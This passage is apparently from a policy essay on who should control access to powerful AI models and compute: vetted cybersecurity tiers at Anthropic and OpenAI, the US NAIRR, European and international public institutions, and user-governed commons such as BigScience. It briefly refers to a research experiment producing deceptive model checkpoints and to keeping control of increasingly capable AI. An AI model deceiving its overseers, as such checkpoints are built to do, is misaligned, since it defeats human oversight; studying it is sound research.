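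The two companies' programmes have since become similar. Anthropic now takes applications, and OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak. In both, approval mainly gives users answers to requests that the models would otherwise refuse. Anthropic's general-release model Fable 5.2 and its restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's published Daybreak rules.

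| Type of work | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday defence | Defense Access: individuals and organisations, after an identity or business check | Daybreak Blue: adults and organisations; individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key |
| Authorised attacks on one's own or a client's systems, as a test | Red Team Access: organisations only, up to 75 users, with proof of their testing work | Daybreak Red: organisations only, with separate approval for the model GPT-6 Cyber |
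| Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Specialized Access: organisations only, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | No separate tier |

Approved users must accept conditions. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, a customer may use the models only for legitimate, defensive and authorised work by its own staff. It may not share its login details, must report suspected misuse immediately, and must pay third parties' claims if its breach of the terms causes harm. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse, and requires separate approval for each service a security firm offers clients.

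### What has to be true of the trusted parties

The case for giving access only to trusted parties starts from the claim that some capabilities would do great harm if a few people misused them. How fast that risk grows with the number of users can be calculated. The case also assumes that the key holder can recognise well-meaning parties, that those parties are competent and will stay well-meaning, and that the key holder has no stake in whom it picks.

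An identity check establishes who applicants are, and a professional certificate shows what they can do, but neither reveals what they intend. Vetting can partly make up for this, because people who have given their names and know that someone is keeping records have a reason to behave. That should deter an ordinary criminal or a tempted employee more than a hostile government, which can set up a real company with qualified staff. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse and that it relies on them only in combination with other safeguards. Vetting can therefore reduce the number of dangerous users, but even one may be too many if the capability could cause a catastrophe.

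A correct judgement can also go out of date, as staff leave and companies change hands. Structured access handles this well on the users' side, because OpenAI's customers must report changes to their application details and either company can cut off a user at once. But users have no equivalent power over the key holder. In 2015 Altman said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone, and by 2026 the company was screening applicants for its most permissive models. The dangers may well justify the change, which Sutskever had foreseen, but people who trusted OpenAI because of its original promise had no way to enforce it.

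Good intentions do not prevent mistakes either. If a partner has poor security, a thief might steal its login and use the model until someone notices. The weights would stay with the company, though, which is an advantage over sending them to trusted laboratories. Vetting can also go wrong. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue, apologised, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of getting back in. A small trusted circle may also lack skills the work requires. Anthropic found that once its partners could discover flaws quickly, verifying, disclosing and repairing them became the bottleneck, and much of that work falls to volunteer maintainers of open-source software. Bostrom's point about bias applies as well, since a key holder that admits few outsiders hears from fewer people who might notice its errors.

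The hardest assumption to defend is that the vetter has no stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models to which they control access. Glasswing's launch partners included Amazon and Google, which are large investors in Anthropic and also sell its models through their cloud services. Both may have been chosen for their reach, since billions of people use their software, and Anthropic also admitted direct competitors. But an outsider cannot tell from the list how much their reach and their ties to Anthropic each counted. Restricting access to trusted parties can still be justified when the vetter has a stake, provided that somebody else sets the criteria or reviews the decisions.

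The Open Secure AI Alliance shows one way to move such decisions away from an interested company. Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026 to develop open tools for securing AI systems, and by August it had more than 120 member organisations, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. On 2 September Nvidia handed it to the Linux Foundation, whose role is to provide neutral ground for organisations that also compete, according to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). This moved the alliance's governance, including its membership terms, from a chipmaker to a nonprofit. The Stack noted that Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral are members but OpenAI and Anthropic are not.

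The Linux Foundation's neutrality between vendors does not make it neutral about openness, however. The title of its *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) makes its view plain, though it was also a Glasswing launch partner. Its task is easier than Anthropic's because the alliance works on open tools, which organisations outside it can still use even though they don't help shape them. The foundation has not yet shown that it could refuse a powerful member access to a dangerous model.

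### Newcomers, foreigners and critics

Vetting relies on track records, which newcomers lack. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been in business for at least a year, publishes information about its services and employs two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also supply a recent contract, test report or client reference. Each requirement is reasonable, but together they favour firms that found clients before these models became important to the work. Individuals cannot apply for this tier, however skilled they are. Anthropic lists routes for companies' own testing teams, security firms and government teams, so a university group would have to apply as one of these. The lowest tier is much easier to enter, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

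Researchers outside the US depend on an American company for access, and sometimes on the US government. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. An engineer who tests a power grid in Brazil or India can get Anthropic's top tier only through a review involving the US government, and American export controls have already interrupted access to one Mythos model. A country might reasonably hesitate to let its cyber defences or safety research depend on permission that another state can withdraw.

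Neither company's published rules exclude its critics, but both leave the company considerable discretion. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access when it judges that activity has broken its policies. OpenAI's terms go further and let it suspend a customer whenever it considers this necessary to protect its services "or its business". In the summer of 2026 OpenAI allowed no appeal against a failed verification. It now sometimes offers a second attempt, but its support staff still cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If a researcher publishes an embarrassing finding about one of these companies and later loses access, the two events may be unrelated, but the researcher has no independent body to ask. Colleagues who need the same access may become more careful about what they publish.

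## The case for a public institution that controls access

A researcher whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can complain only to the company. Supporters of a public institution accept that somebody must be able to refuse access to dangerous capabilities, but they want that power to go to a body that works under published rules and answers to elected governments. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, gives the moral argument in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He says that highly advanced AI exposes everyone to danger, including people who never agreed to it, and concludes that neither a company seeking profit nor a single government seeking national advantage should decide how to build it.

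That argument also counts against a purely national institution. But a government can set one up without negotiating with other governments, and the United States has gone furthest in planning one.

### The American plan

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress asked for a plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing, data, software and training. Twelve experts from universities, government and private organisations worked on it for 18 months. Their report, NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), splits control among several bodies:

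- A steering committee of senior officials from many federal agencies sets the strategy, approves the budget and chooses who supplies computing and data.
- One agency pays for daily operations and supervises them through an office of 8 to 10 federal staff. A majority of the task force wanted this to be the NSF.
- A non-governmental operator runs the website through which researchers apply, writes the access policies and organises the review of applications.
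- Universities, national laboratories and companies own the machines and provide time on them.
- Four boards, for science, technology, ethics and users, advise the operator, and an outside evaluator checks the results.

Researchers could receive computing time as part of a federal research grant or apply to the operator for it. Staff would answer a request worth about $1,000 within two weeks, while expert panels would judge bigger projects every quarter. The operator's leaders could allocate 5 to 10% of all computing time at their discretion, for emergencies such as a pandemic. Most users would be researchers and students at American universities, nonprofits and public agencies, along with small firms that hold federal research grants.

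The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would go to computing, data and other resources, bought in three rounds two years apart to keep the equipment current. The operator would need $55 million to $65 million a year. The task force also wanted at least one machine able to train a model with a trillion parameters.

These arrangements offer a rejected applicant more than a company does. The operator would have to publish its rules, a register of projects and an annual report, and the ethics board would hear complaints. But the operator would choose the board's members, and the board could only advise.

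The plan covers dangerous models in much less detail. Its secure zone is for sensitive data such as health records and confidential government files, and its criteria for screening projects concern privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Under the plan, federally funded work should normally be open source, with exceptions for small firms and protected data. These rules protect the people whose data researchers use, but they would not stop someone from publishing a model that could harm others.

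### What the pilot has delivered

NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 that relied largely on existing public machines and gifts. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) lists 26 companies and nonprofits that contributed voluntarily, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. By April 2025, researchers had made more than 600 requests, and 350 approved projects were under way. These figures do not give a rejection rate, because some of the other requests may still have been under review. By September 2026, the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF.

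Most of these projects must have been small by the standards of AI companies. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, estimated in 2024 that the pilot's machines equalled about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The pilot's AI projects could use only part of that capacity, about 3.3 million hours, each on either a single chip or a node, which may hold several chips. An equal split among the 350 projects of April 2025 would give each about 9,400 hours, slightly more than one chip or node running for a year. Actual grants vary widely. Nvidia's contribution gives a project at least four of its DGX machines for at least a month, according to AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*. A DGX machine normally has eight chips, so the minimum is 32 chips. Marin used 768 for its latest model. A group could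 retrain or examine a moderately large open-weight model with 32 chips, but could not train anything near the frontier.

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) explains how the pilot distributes its resources. Applicants send a short proposal, at least two experts review it, and a committee matches successful projects with machines. Applicants hear the result within three months. Newcomers can first ask for a three-month trial on one machine, which takes about two weeks to approve and lets them gather the evidence they need for a larger application. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's cybersecurity programme offers newcomers anything similar at its higher tiers.

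But the companies keep some control over access. Every organisation that supplies resources has a representative on the matching committee. Only applicants who request government-funded resources alone can ask to stay hidden from the companies, so a scientist who wants to test OpenAI's models with donated credits cannot hide the project from OpenAI. Donors can also stop giving. In January 2026 the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were all listed as "on pause".

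The pilot would probably welcome the deception experiment described earlier, since its priorities include AI interpretability, security and trust. Its reviewers consider whether a project fits those priorities, is feasible and ready to start, needs the resources, and has a capable team, but their criteria don't include possible misuse. The pilot also requires researchers to make their results openly available, which would put pressure on the group to publish its deceptive checkpoints. A public institution can therefore control access to computing carefully while paying little attention to what researchers release.

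### From pilot to permanent service

On 1 September 2026 NSF announced an operations center to turn the pilot into a lasting service. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, for $35 million over five years. That averages $7 million a year, a small fraction of what the task force wanted for the operator. The center will coordinate the suppliers, build a single website for applications and train users. NSF keeps oversight through its own programme office, under NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NSF promises a user forum in the announcement, which does not mention an ethics board.

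The award pays for coordination, so large new machines need other funding. NSF is separately spending about $457 million on a national computing facility, led by the Texas center, that Antypas expected to open in the 2027 fiscal year. However, the facility will serve every branch of science and engineering, not only AI.

Public money also brings political risk. In 2023 the task force made greater diversity among AI researchers one of the resource's four goals. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reports that from April 2025 NSF cancelled many grants that the Trump administration's cost-cutting office considered too focused on diversity, including some on detecting deepfakes. The pilot survived, and the new center's deputy director presents it as support for the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme to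 speed up science with AI. Voters are entitled to change what their government pays for, but researchers who depend on one agency can lose access for reasons unrelated to the quality or safety of their work.

### Europe, Britain and Switzerland

The European Union's AI factories are supercomputing centres with support staff, mainly for start-ups, smaller companies and researchers. They belong to EuroHPC, a partnership through which the EU and national governments buy and run supercomputers. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, reports in its plan *Building CERN for AI* that the rules cap investment in computing at €400 million per factory, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips at the time. It also criticises the factories for having no research strategy of their own and no governance designed for increasingly capable and autonomous systems.

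Britain's AI Research Resource combines two publicly funded machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Universities host them, and the government and its research funding agency decide which projects get time on them. As with the American and EU schemes, the resource provides computing power and its users build the models.

Switzerland went further, because the public institutions behind Apertus own the machine, train the model and decide what to release, without depending on a company's donated credits. This shows that public bodies can hold every key themselves. But this arrangement also concentrates control in two universities and their computing centre, and outsiders who want the next model trained differently have to persuade them.

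### A European institution that would build its own models

The Centre for Future Generations wants a much larger project than Apertus. Its proposed institution would research how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, train large models, and develop uses for them in fields such as medicine and energy. It would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, member governments and companies would pay. The Centre had asked for €35 billion in an earlier report, *CERN for AI*.

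Research would follow two tracks. The first would copy ARPA, the American defence agency behind the ARPANET. A programme director would spend three months defending a plan before the institution's leaders and independent experts. If they approved it, the director would have wide freedom for five to seven years to fund teams at universities and companies across Europe. The second track would be for sensitive work, such as AI for cybersecurity, and for work that needs one team working closely together, such as training the largest models. Full-time staff would do this work in-house, often in secure facilities with few outside collaborators. At least a quarter of all spending would go to basic research on subjects such as interpretability.

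A board of national representatives would have the final say on strategy but would leave daily decisions to the management. Companies could advise the institution but not govern it. Two independent expert boards would report to the national representatives, one on whether the institution was keeping to its mission and the other on training and releasing models. The founders would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join on a lower tier, without votes or access to the most sensitive work. The institution would also agree beforehand which advances in AI should trigger extra checks on its leaders, so that it would not have to invent those checks in a crisis.

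Under the plan, the institution would start by publishing its models openly. Once models became too dangerous for that, it would license their weights to qualified companies in return for help funding its research. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and let customers use those models only through its own servers.

This answers the question Konwinski left open about what a commons should withhold, but it creates a conflict of interest. An openly published model earns nothing, while licences and hosted access bring in money, possibly more than the research programmes need. Like a company, the institution would therefore gain financially from judging a model too dangerous to publish. The expert board on releases would offer some protection by helping to enforce the safety rules, but the member states would approve those rules and might share the income.

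### Other international designs

Brundage would not build a European competitor. He wants the leading companies and many countries to merge their most advanced work into one civilian project, with the United States leading at first and China joining early enough to matter. The project would go through four overlapping steps:

1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. Speed up safety research, and agree on a plan for making AI far more capable without losing control of it.
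3. Carry out the plan, pooling chips, engineers and trade secrets.
4. Share the benefits worldwide, through remote access to the strongest models and, where it is safe, by publishing weaker ones.

Like Bostrom, Brundage thinks a clear lead would let a project slow down when it met a safety problem. He knows that such a project could also concentrate power, so he wants to keep the technology in one place and spread out the decisions about it. The public could help set the rules for how the AI behaves and how much risk is acceptable. The most serious decisions would need broad consent, much as American states must ratify a change to the constitution. People chosen by lot could make some of the other decisions. Companies could each start by contributing 1% of their chips and then gradually add more, under contracts that bind nobody until enough companies have signed.

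*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published through Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership that excludes the United States and China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with strong AI researchers but too little money and computing to reach the frontier alone. The partnership would have a few core sites and use machines in many member countries, such as Germany's Jupiter, with 24,000 chips. Members might receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. The founders would decide whether to license, host or publish the models, or combine these methods, though the blueprint assumes licensing for illustration. Its 29 authors argue that a group of countries with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold a technology from everyone else. This is reassuring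 if the danger is monopoly, but the same disagreements could stop the members from withholding a model that really is too dangerous to release.

Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) proposes an international laboratory with public and private partners, built on open infrastructure. European governments backed Airbus because none of their aircraft makers could compete alone with Boeing, and Airbus became the world's largest aircraft maker. The comparison supports pooling money to make a competitive product. It is weaker support for public control, since Airbus is now a listed company and governments own only a minority of its shares.

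Holger Hoos, a computer scientist in Aachen who also signed the bridge-powers blueprint, wants a closer copy of CERN. He and Morten Irgens call for a single European research centre that governments would found by treaty and run publicly, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). They think the EU's current projects use CERN's name but lack its independence and stability. The Centre for Future Generations rejects a treaty because it would take too long, and prefers a form of partnership under existing EU law. EuroHPC, which has that form, was operating ten months after it was proposed. But the EU can change or close a body created by regulation more easily than a treaty organisation, so the faster route would leave the centre less protected from later governments.

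| Design | Who owns the machines | Who allocates | Who may use them | What is released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, as the NAIRR Task Force planned it | Universities, national laboratories, companies | Federal agencies and a non-governmental operator | US-based researchers and students, some small firms | Federally funded work, with exceptions for small firms and protected data |
| EU AI factories | EuroHPC and host countries | EuroHPC and the host centres | Start-ups, smaller firms, researchers | Users' own results, under the terms of their grant |
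| Britain's AI Research Resource | Publicly funded, at universities | Government and its research funder | British researchers and smaller firms | Users' own results, under the terms of their grant |
| Apertus | Swiss national computing centre | The universities and the centre | The project's researchers | Weights, data, code and checkpoints, under a use policy |
| Centre for Future Generations | The institution and host countries | Management and programme directors, within the members' strategy | Staff and partners, by security level | Open models at first, then licensed weights, then hosted access |
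| Brundage | Companies and governments in the coalition | The coalition, with public input | Members, and outside safety researchers under supervision | Remote access to the strongest models; weaker ones possibly open |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Member countries | Appointed managers under members' oversight | Members, perhaps by contribution | Founders decide; licensing assumed |

### How far the CERN comparison holds

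Governments have shared expensive machines at CERN for decades, and how they do it is a useful guide to sharing a computing cluster. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, scientific committees judge which experiments deserve time on the accelerators, and thousands of visiting scientists take part.

CERN is a much less useful precedent for deciding what to release. Its 1953 founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. It can do this while closely guarding the accelerator because the results are hard to misuse. A precise measurement of the Higgs boson does not help anyone build a weapon, and collision data has little use outside physics. An AI cluster produces model weights, which can be dangerous in themselves. For some models, controlling access to the cluster would achieve little if the institution then published the weights.

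CERN also has no commercial rivals. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and no company was going to build a better one before it first ran in 2008. The Centre for Future Generations expects AI chips to last about four years, so an AI institution that moved at CERN's speed would have scrapped several generations of equipment in that time. CERN also spends only a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, while the institution the think tank proposes would need at least €10 billion.

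The Baruch Plan may be a closer precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control the dangerous parts of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused and the plan failed. Brundage accepts that his project resembles it and might fail in the same way, but he sees two differences that could help. Private companies started modern AI, so armies do not yet own it. A few firms also dominate the supply of advanced chips, which makes large secret projects harder. The second advantage shrinks as China builds its own chip industry.

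### Slowness

The law that led to the NAIRR took effect in January 2021, but the NAIRR's operations center came more than five years later. Antypas listed faster access to computing among the needs that the pilot's first year revealed. To avoid such delays, the Centre for Future Generations would exempt the institution's managers from the usual public rules on pay, hiring and purchasing. EuroHPC launched quickly but had only 36 staff at the end of 2023, which the Centre blames on hiring restrictions that EuroHPC imposed on itself and confusion over who was in charge. Brundage adds that a public project should leave to companies whatever they do better, and should decide in advance how to close down if it fails.

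A group that waits three months for computing time loses three months of research, while a three-month wait before publishing a powerful model might reveal a danger that nobody could undo after release. An institution could therefore allocate computing time quickly and approve releases slowly, but most of these designs do not clearly separate the two decisions.

### Capture by governments

Because national representatives may favour their own industries over the common mission, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, would limit them to broad strategy. It still prefers politicians on the board to a neutral-looking board that governments influence behind the scenes. Its model is the European Space Agency, where a council of member states sets strategy and a director general runs operations. But that agency also gives each country's industry contracts roughly in proportion to what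 the country pays in. The think tank's plan would spread research programmes and data centres across Europe, partly so that more countries benefit. Such bargains may be necessary to get governments to pay, but they can misallocate chips and money.

Brundage worries about a more hostile kind of capture, in which a country or company with a secret AI project could use its votes to delay the joint project while it caught up. People chosen by lot would have no such project to protect, though they would depend on experts to explain the choices. Public ownership also doesn't guarantee that foreigners will keep their access, since governments can make scientific cooperation depend on foreign policy. CERN's members did this when they ended its agreement with Russia in 2024.

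### One target for thieves

A thief who broke into a single world project could take everyone's best work at once, so Brundage puts security first and would pool the companies' secrets only later. He wants the project to meet the highest level on a security scale from the research organisation RAND, which means defending against the most capable governments. Each team would know only part of the method, so no single leaker could reveal all of it, and a body such as America's National Security Agency might regularly try to break in to test its defences. But dividing up knowledge makes it harder for outsiders to trust the project, and a large role for American intelligence would make it look like an American weapon.

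Several companies already hold models of similar strength, so a thief can choose the one with the weakest defences. Brundage's merger could reduce this risk, but only if the companies stopped building frontier models of their own. The European institution would leave those companies in place and become one more target. Its second stage of release would increase the risk further, because thieves could also steal the weights from any company that licensed them.

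## The case for letting users govern the infrastructure

Researchers who depend on a shared cluster usually work under rules that other people wrote, whether a nonprofit, a company or a government runs it. Supporters of user governance object to all three arrangements for that reason. They argue that a cluster is only a service, however good, until its users help make the rules and it becomes a commons. Openness alone does not meet this objection. If anyone can download a model but one company owns the chips that trained it, that company still decides what the next model will be.

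Garrido-Merchán's definition of commons-governed AI requires a defined community to set its own rules on who may use the shared resource, who contributes to it and who benefits.

### Ostrom's eight principles

The idea comes from the eight design principles in Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990). Shared resources that failed tended to lack these principles. The table lists each one in plain words, with an invented example of a rule for a shared AI cluster.

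| Principle | In plain words | Example of a rule for a shared AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows what the shared resource is and who may use it | Only research groups at member institutions may run jobs, and a public list names the machines, datasets and models in the pool |
| Fitting rules | Rules suit local conditions, and what people take matches what they give | A group that uses more than 10,000 chip hours a year lends the cluster an engineer for two weeks |
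| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Users elect the board that allocates chip time, and any 50 users can call a vote on a rule |
| Monitoring | The people who check on users are users themselves or answer to them | Two users, elected each year, inspect the job logs and publish what they find |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and grow with the offence | A first breach of the terms of use brings a warning, a second a month's suspension, and a third expulsion |
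| Dispute resolution | People can settle conflicts quickly and cheaply | Three users from uninvolved institutions review a disputed refusal within two weeks, free of charge |
| Right to organise | Governments accept that the community may make its own rules | The agency that pays for the cluster agrees in writing to overrule the users only if they break the law |
| Nested layers | Large systems have several levels, each with its own tasks | A national council sets each university's share of chip time, and the university divides it among its groups |

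A cluster's community could adopt most of these rules without much trouble, since the cluster's software already records every job and its operators can suspend an account in seconds. The principles are much harder to apply to the cluster's products. The community can decide who may log in, but it cannot control who uses weights that anyone can copy. Its monitors can read the cluster's logs but cannot see what people do with the weights on other machines. Sanctions are also less effective, because an expelled member still has a copy of the weights.

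Collective choice raises a harder problem. When fishers make the rules for a fishery, they suffer if the rules are bad, because overfishing reduces their own future catch. But if the users of an AI cluster publish a dangerous model, most of the victims will be people who never used the cluster. In the deception experiment, for instance, the researchers would gain from publishing their checkpoints, while strangers would bear most of the risk. Users are therefore better placed to divide chip time among themselves than to decide on releases, unless outsiders also get a say.

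### How far public schemes are from self-government

Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy crosses the eight principles with five layers in a grid: energy, compute, data, models, and shared knowledge such as benchmarks. He rates how well existing institutions apply each principle to each layer, on a four-point scale from nascent to mature. Data rates highest, because trusts and member-owned cooperatives already give people legal ways to manage it together. Graduated sanctions are among the least developed, since in most arrangements the only penalty for breaking the rules is exclusion. The ratings are his own judgement of the published literature, and he presents them as a map rather than a measurement.

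Garrido-Merchán finds that public compute schemes monitor use well and have official backing, but are far from being governed by their users. He calls the American NAIRR a quasi-commons because administrators decide who is eligible and how much time each project gets. The European supercomputing partnership EuroHPC is his clearest example of nested layers, with national centres inside an EU-wide body, but its users have no more power than the NAIRR's. The NAIRR's planners gave its user board only an advisory role, so this finding doesn't depend on his scores. To give users more control, he suggests an elected allocation board or a council of the institutions that use the machines.

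He also argues that a community that controls only one layer is fragile. If volunteers build a model together but own no chips, they depend on whoever supplies the chips for their next model.

### Who gains from openness and public compute

In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and Myers West (2023) make a similar argument about open models in general. They accept that the most open projects let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend a model, and they take no position on whether openness is good or bad overall. But they point out that openness doesn't give anyone the means to build a large model from scratch or run one for many users. Even noncommercial projects usually lease their computing from large technology companies. Publishing a model also reveals less than publishing ordinary software, because nobody can predict from the code and documentation exactly how a model will behave.

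Large companies can profit from openness. If outside programmers build on a company's model, the company gets improvements it did not pay for, and its technical choices become the standard that others must follow. The open label is also useful in politics. When the EU was drafting its AI Act, some of the loudest calls to exempt open-source AI came from the large technology companies that open AI is supposed to challenge. Meta called its Llama 2 model open source, although the Open Source Initiative said it was not.

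Apertus is one exception to the argument about leased computing, because public universities built it on a public machine. But that machine runs on Nvidia's chips, so the universities still depended on a company, though for chips rather than leased computing.

Data & Society and AI Now, a research institute critical of the technology industry, made a related argument against the NAIRR to the task force planning it (AI Now Institute and Data & Society, 2021). They said that, for years to come, the NAIRR could only license its infrastructure from the companies whose power it was supposed to balance, so public money would help those companies expand. Researchers would learn to work with the companies' tools, which shape the questions they can ask, and governments would find it harder to regulate firms on which their own science depended. The two institutes noted that a commission led by Google's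 former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had backed the plan. They advised against building shared infrastructure at all, and recommended spending the money instead on neglected disciplines and on giving the public more control over AI.

Supporters of the resource, three of them from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, replied in The Hill that the government should pay for commercial cloud credits in the short term while building public computing for the long term. Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) reports that AI Now's co-director, Sarah Myers West, was still sceptical after the pilot began. Kak and Myers West later warned that a proposal to spend $32 billion of public money on AI research could also strengthen the companies that own the infrastructure.

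The pilot has partly confirmed this prediction. Its corporate donors keep some control over access, and a researcher who trains on donated credits may later become a paying customer. But the pilot also uses public supercomputers, so the two institutes were wrong that no alternative to the big companies existed. The problems with donated credits are reasons to prefer publicly owned machines, but they do not show that governments should build nothing.

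### Institutions that keep models running

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept much of the critique of open AI but, unlike AI Now, conclude that open-source AI needs public institutions to run and maintain its models. Volunteers can maintain ordinary open-source software on normal computers, but a large model needs expensive chips every time somebody uses it, and engineers to keep it working. Companies that host models also learn from their users' questions and corrections, while for an open model this information is scattered among many hosts.

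Tan and colleagues describe a newer version of the unpaid labour that worried Widder and colleagues. Many open-source programmers now subscribe to a company's coding agent. As they explain what they want and correct its mistakes, they produce valuable training data that the company's software can record.

The remedy has four parts: public money for running models as well as training them, access for people outside the large companies, hosts that answer to the public, and commitments from private firms. Small versions already exist. The nonprofit Public AI Inference Utility uses donated computing from several countries to offer free access to Apertus. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States lets researchers remotely examine and alter the internal workings of open-weight models, so they don't have to host the models.

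As evidence that public support matters, Tan and colleagues compare monthly downloads in January 2026. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had about 6 million and a small Olmo model had 170,000, while an audio model that LAION had trained with public computing had 14 million. The comparison is suggestive at best, because people use audio models and language models for different purposes. Tan and colleagues concede that Europe spread its public computing across so many national language projects that none had enough to reach the frontier.

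Tan and colleagues anticipate the objection that public bodies are inefficient and easy for special interests to capture. They cite public successes, such as GPS and the Hubble telescope, and institutions that resist capture, such as CERN. Tan and three of his seven co-authors have a stake in this approach because they belong to the Public AI Network, which promotes it.

Their proposal would reduce dependence on cloud companies but would not by itself create a commons in Ostrom's sense. They would make the hosts accountable to the public but don't say what vote, if any, users would have. A public owner could still hand allocation to a board that users elect, which would combine their proposal with Garrido-Merchán's.

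### BigScience: a thousand volunteers and a public supercomputer

The largest trial of user government in AI so far is probably BigScience, which built the language model BLOOM. It began with talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the two French public bodies that own and operate the Jean Zay supercomputer. They decided to train a very large language model, and the project won a grant of computing time. Volunteers then began joining in May 2021. More than 1,200 people eventually registered, according to Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*.

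The volunteers organised themselves into working groups, which grew in number from 10 to 30 and covered subjects from data collection to law and carbon emissions. Anyone could propose a new group. The chairs met every two weeks and were supposed to warn other groups about decisions that affected those groups. A group went ahead with a decision once it had dealt with every concern from people who were directly affected or had relevant expertise. Most discussion was in writing so that people in different time zones could join in. The members also wrote an ethical charter together and adopted the final version by questionnaire to reach those who had no time for the debates.

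The volunteers could not change some of the limits on this process. The computing grant's dates set the deadline for the training data, so some groups had to collect data while others were still agreeing how to govern it, though that agreement should have come first. When seeking consensus risked missing a deadline, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to solve the problem. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without those staff.

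Training BLOOM took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia chips and produced a model with 176 billion weights that covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that the model matched or beat Meta's similarly sized OPT on a set of English tests when each model first saw one worked example. It generally did worse than OPT without an example.

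BigScience's members chose to publish BLOOM's weights but restrict their use. The model's Responsible AI License lets anyone use it for free, subject to 13 restrictions based on the charter and on the model's known limitations. The code has an ordinary open-source licence. Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023), in *Stronger Together*, explain that a charter is hard to enforce without a legal document, and that the consequences of breaking a licence vary greatly between countries. BigScience never became a legal entity, so it could not sue anyone in its own name. Its licence would not count as open source under the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition, which requires freedom to use a system for any purpose, as Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) note. A community that governs itself may therefore choose to be less open than a company that publishes weights without conditions.

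The organised work ended with a final workshop in May 2022, and BLOOM came out that July. Members produced at least 16 papers besides those on the model and its data, and started several new projects, including BigCode, which trained models to write programs. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes how BigCode made decisions, paid for its work and handled consent and release, so that later projects could copy its methods.

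BigScience did not become a permanent institution. Its members governed the data, the design and the licence, but the French public bodies controlled the machine and Hugging Face employed the key staff. Once the grant ended, the community had no chips to train a successor. BigScience trained BLOOM on 366 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of what Marin used for its latest model, and BLOOM is now far behind. Garrido-Merchán treats BLOOM as an example of a durable type of commons because the project shared computing, weights and documentation, but its history supports his warning about fragility better than his claim about durability.

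### Slowness and the active few

Critics of user governance usually object that it is slow and that the few people who attend meetings end up in charge. BigScience partly supports the second objection. Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the published results to only 365 people, about three in ten of those who registered, though others may have helped in ways that left no record. The 24 people who answered the closing survey rated the project highly, but that is little evidence of what the other participants thought. Some respondents found it hard to join late, disliked the dominance of English, or wanted more central direction.

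Most respondents were not paid to join. In such a project, an employer that gives its staff time to attend every meeting can gain influence without seeking it. Other voting systems can make this worse. Garrido-Merchán warns that in online organisations where members vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold, the richest can take over. A cluster that gave votes in proportion to chip hours would have the same problem, because its heaviest users would decide who got the next hours, so one vote for each research group would be safer.

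BigScience went from its first organised work to a published model in about 18 months, while the NAIRR's pilot opened three years after the law behind it took effect. BigScience had an easier task, since it used an existing machine for one project and did not have to create a lasting service. But it shows that a large group can decide by consensus and still finish on time if it has a fixed deadline and some paid staff.

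A permanent cluster would probably need elected representatives. The communities in Ostrom's 1990 book had between 50 and 15,000 members, so the number of researchers alone is not an obstacle. But those members depended heavily on their fishery or pasture, often for generations, while a doctoral student may use a cluster for three years and then leave. Few students will regularly attend meetings about its upkeep, but they might vote once a year for a board whose members are paid for their time and serve limited terms.

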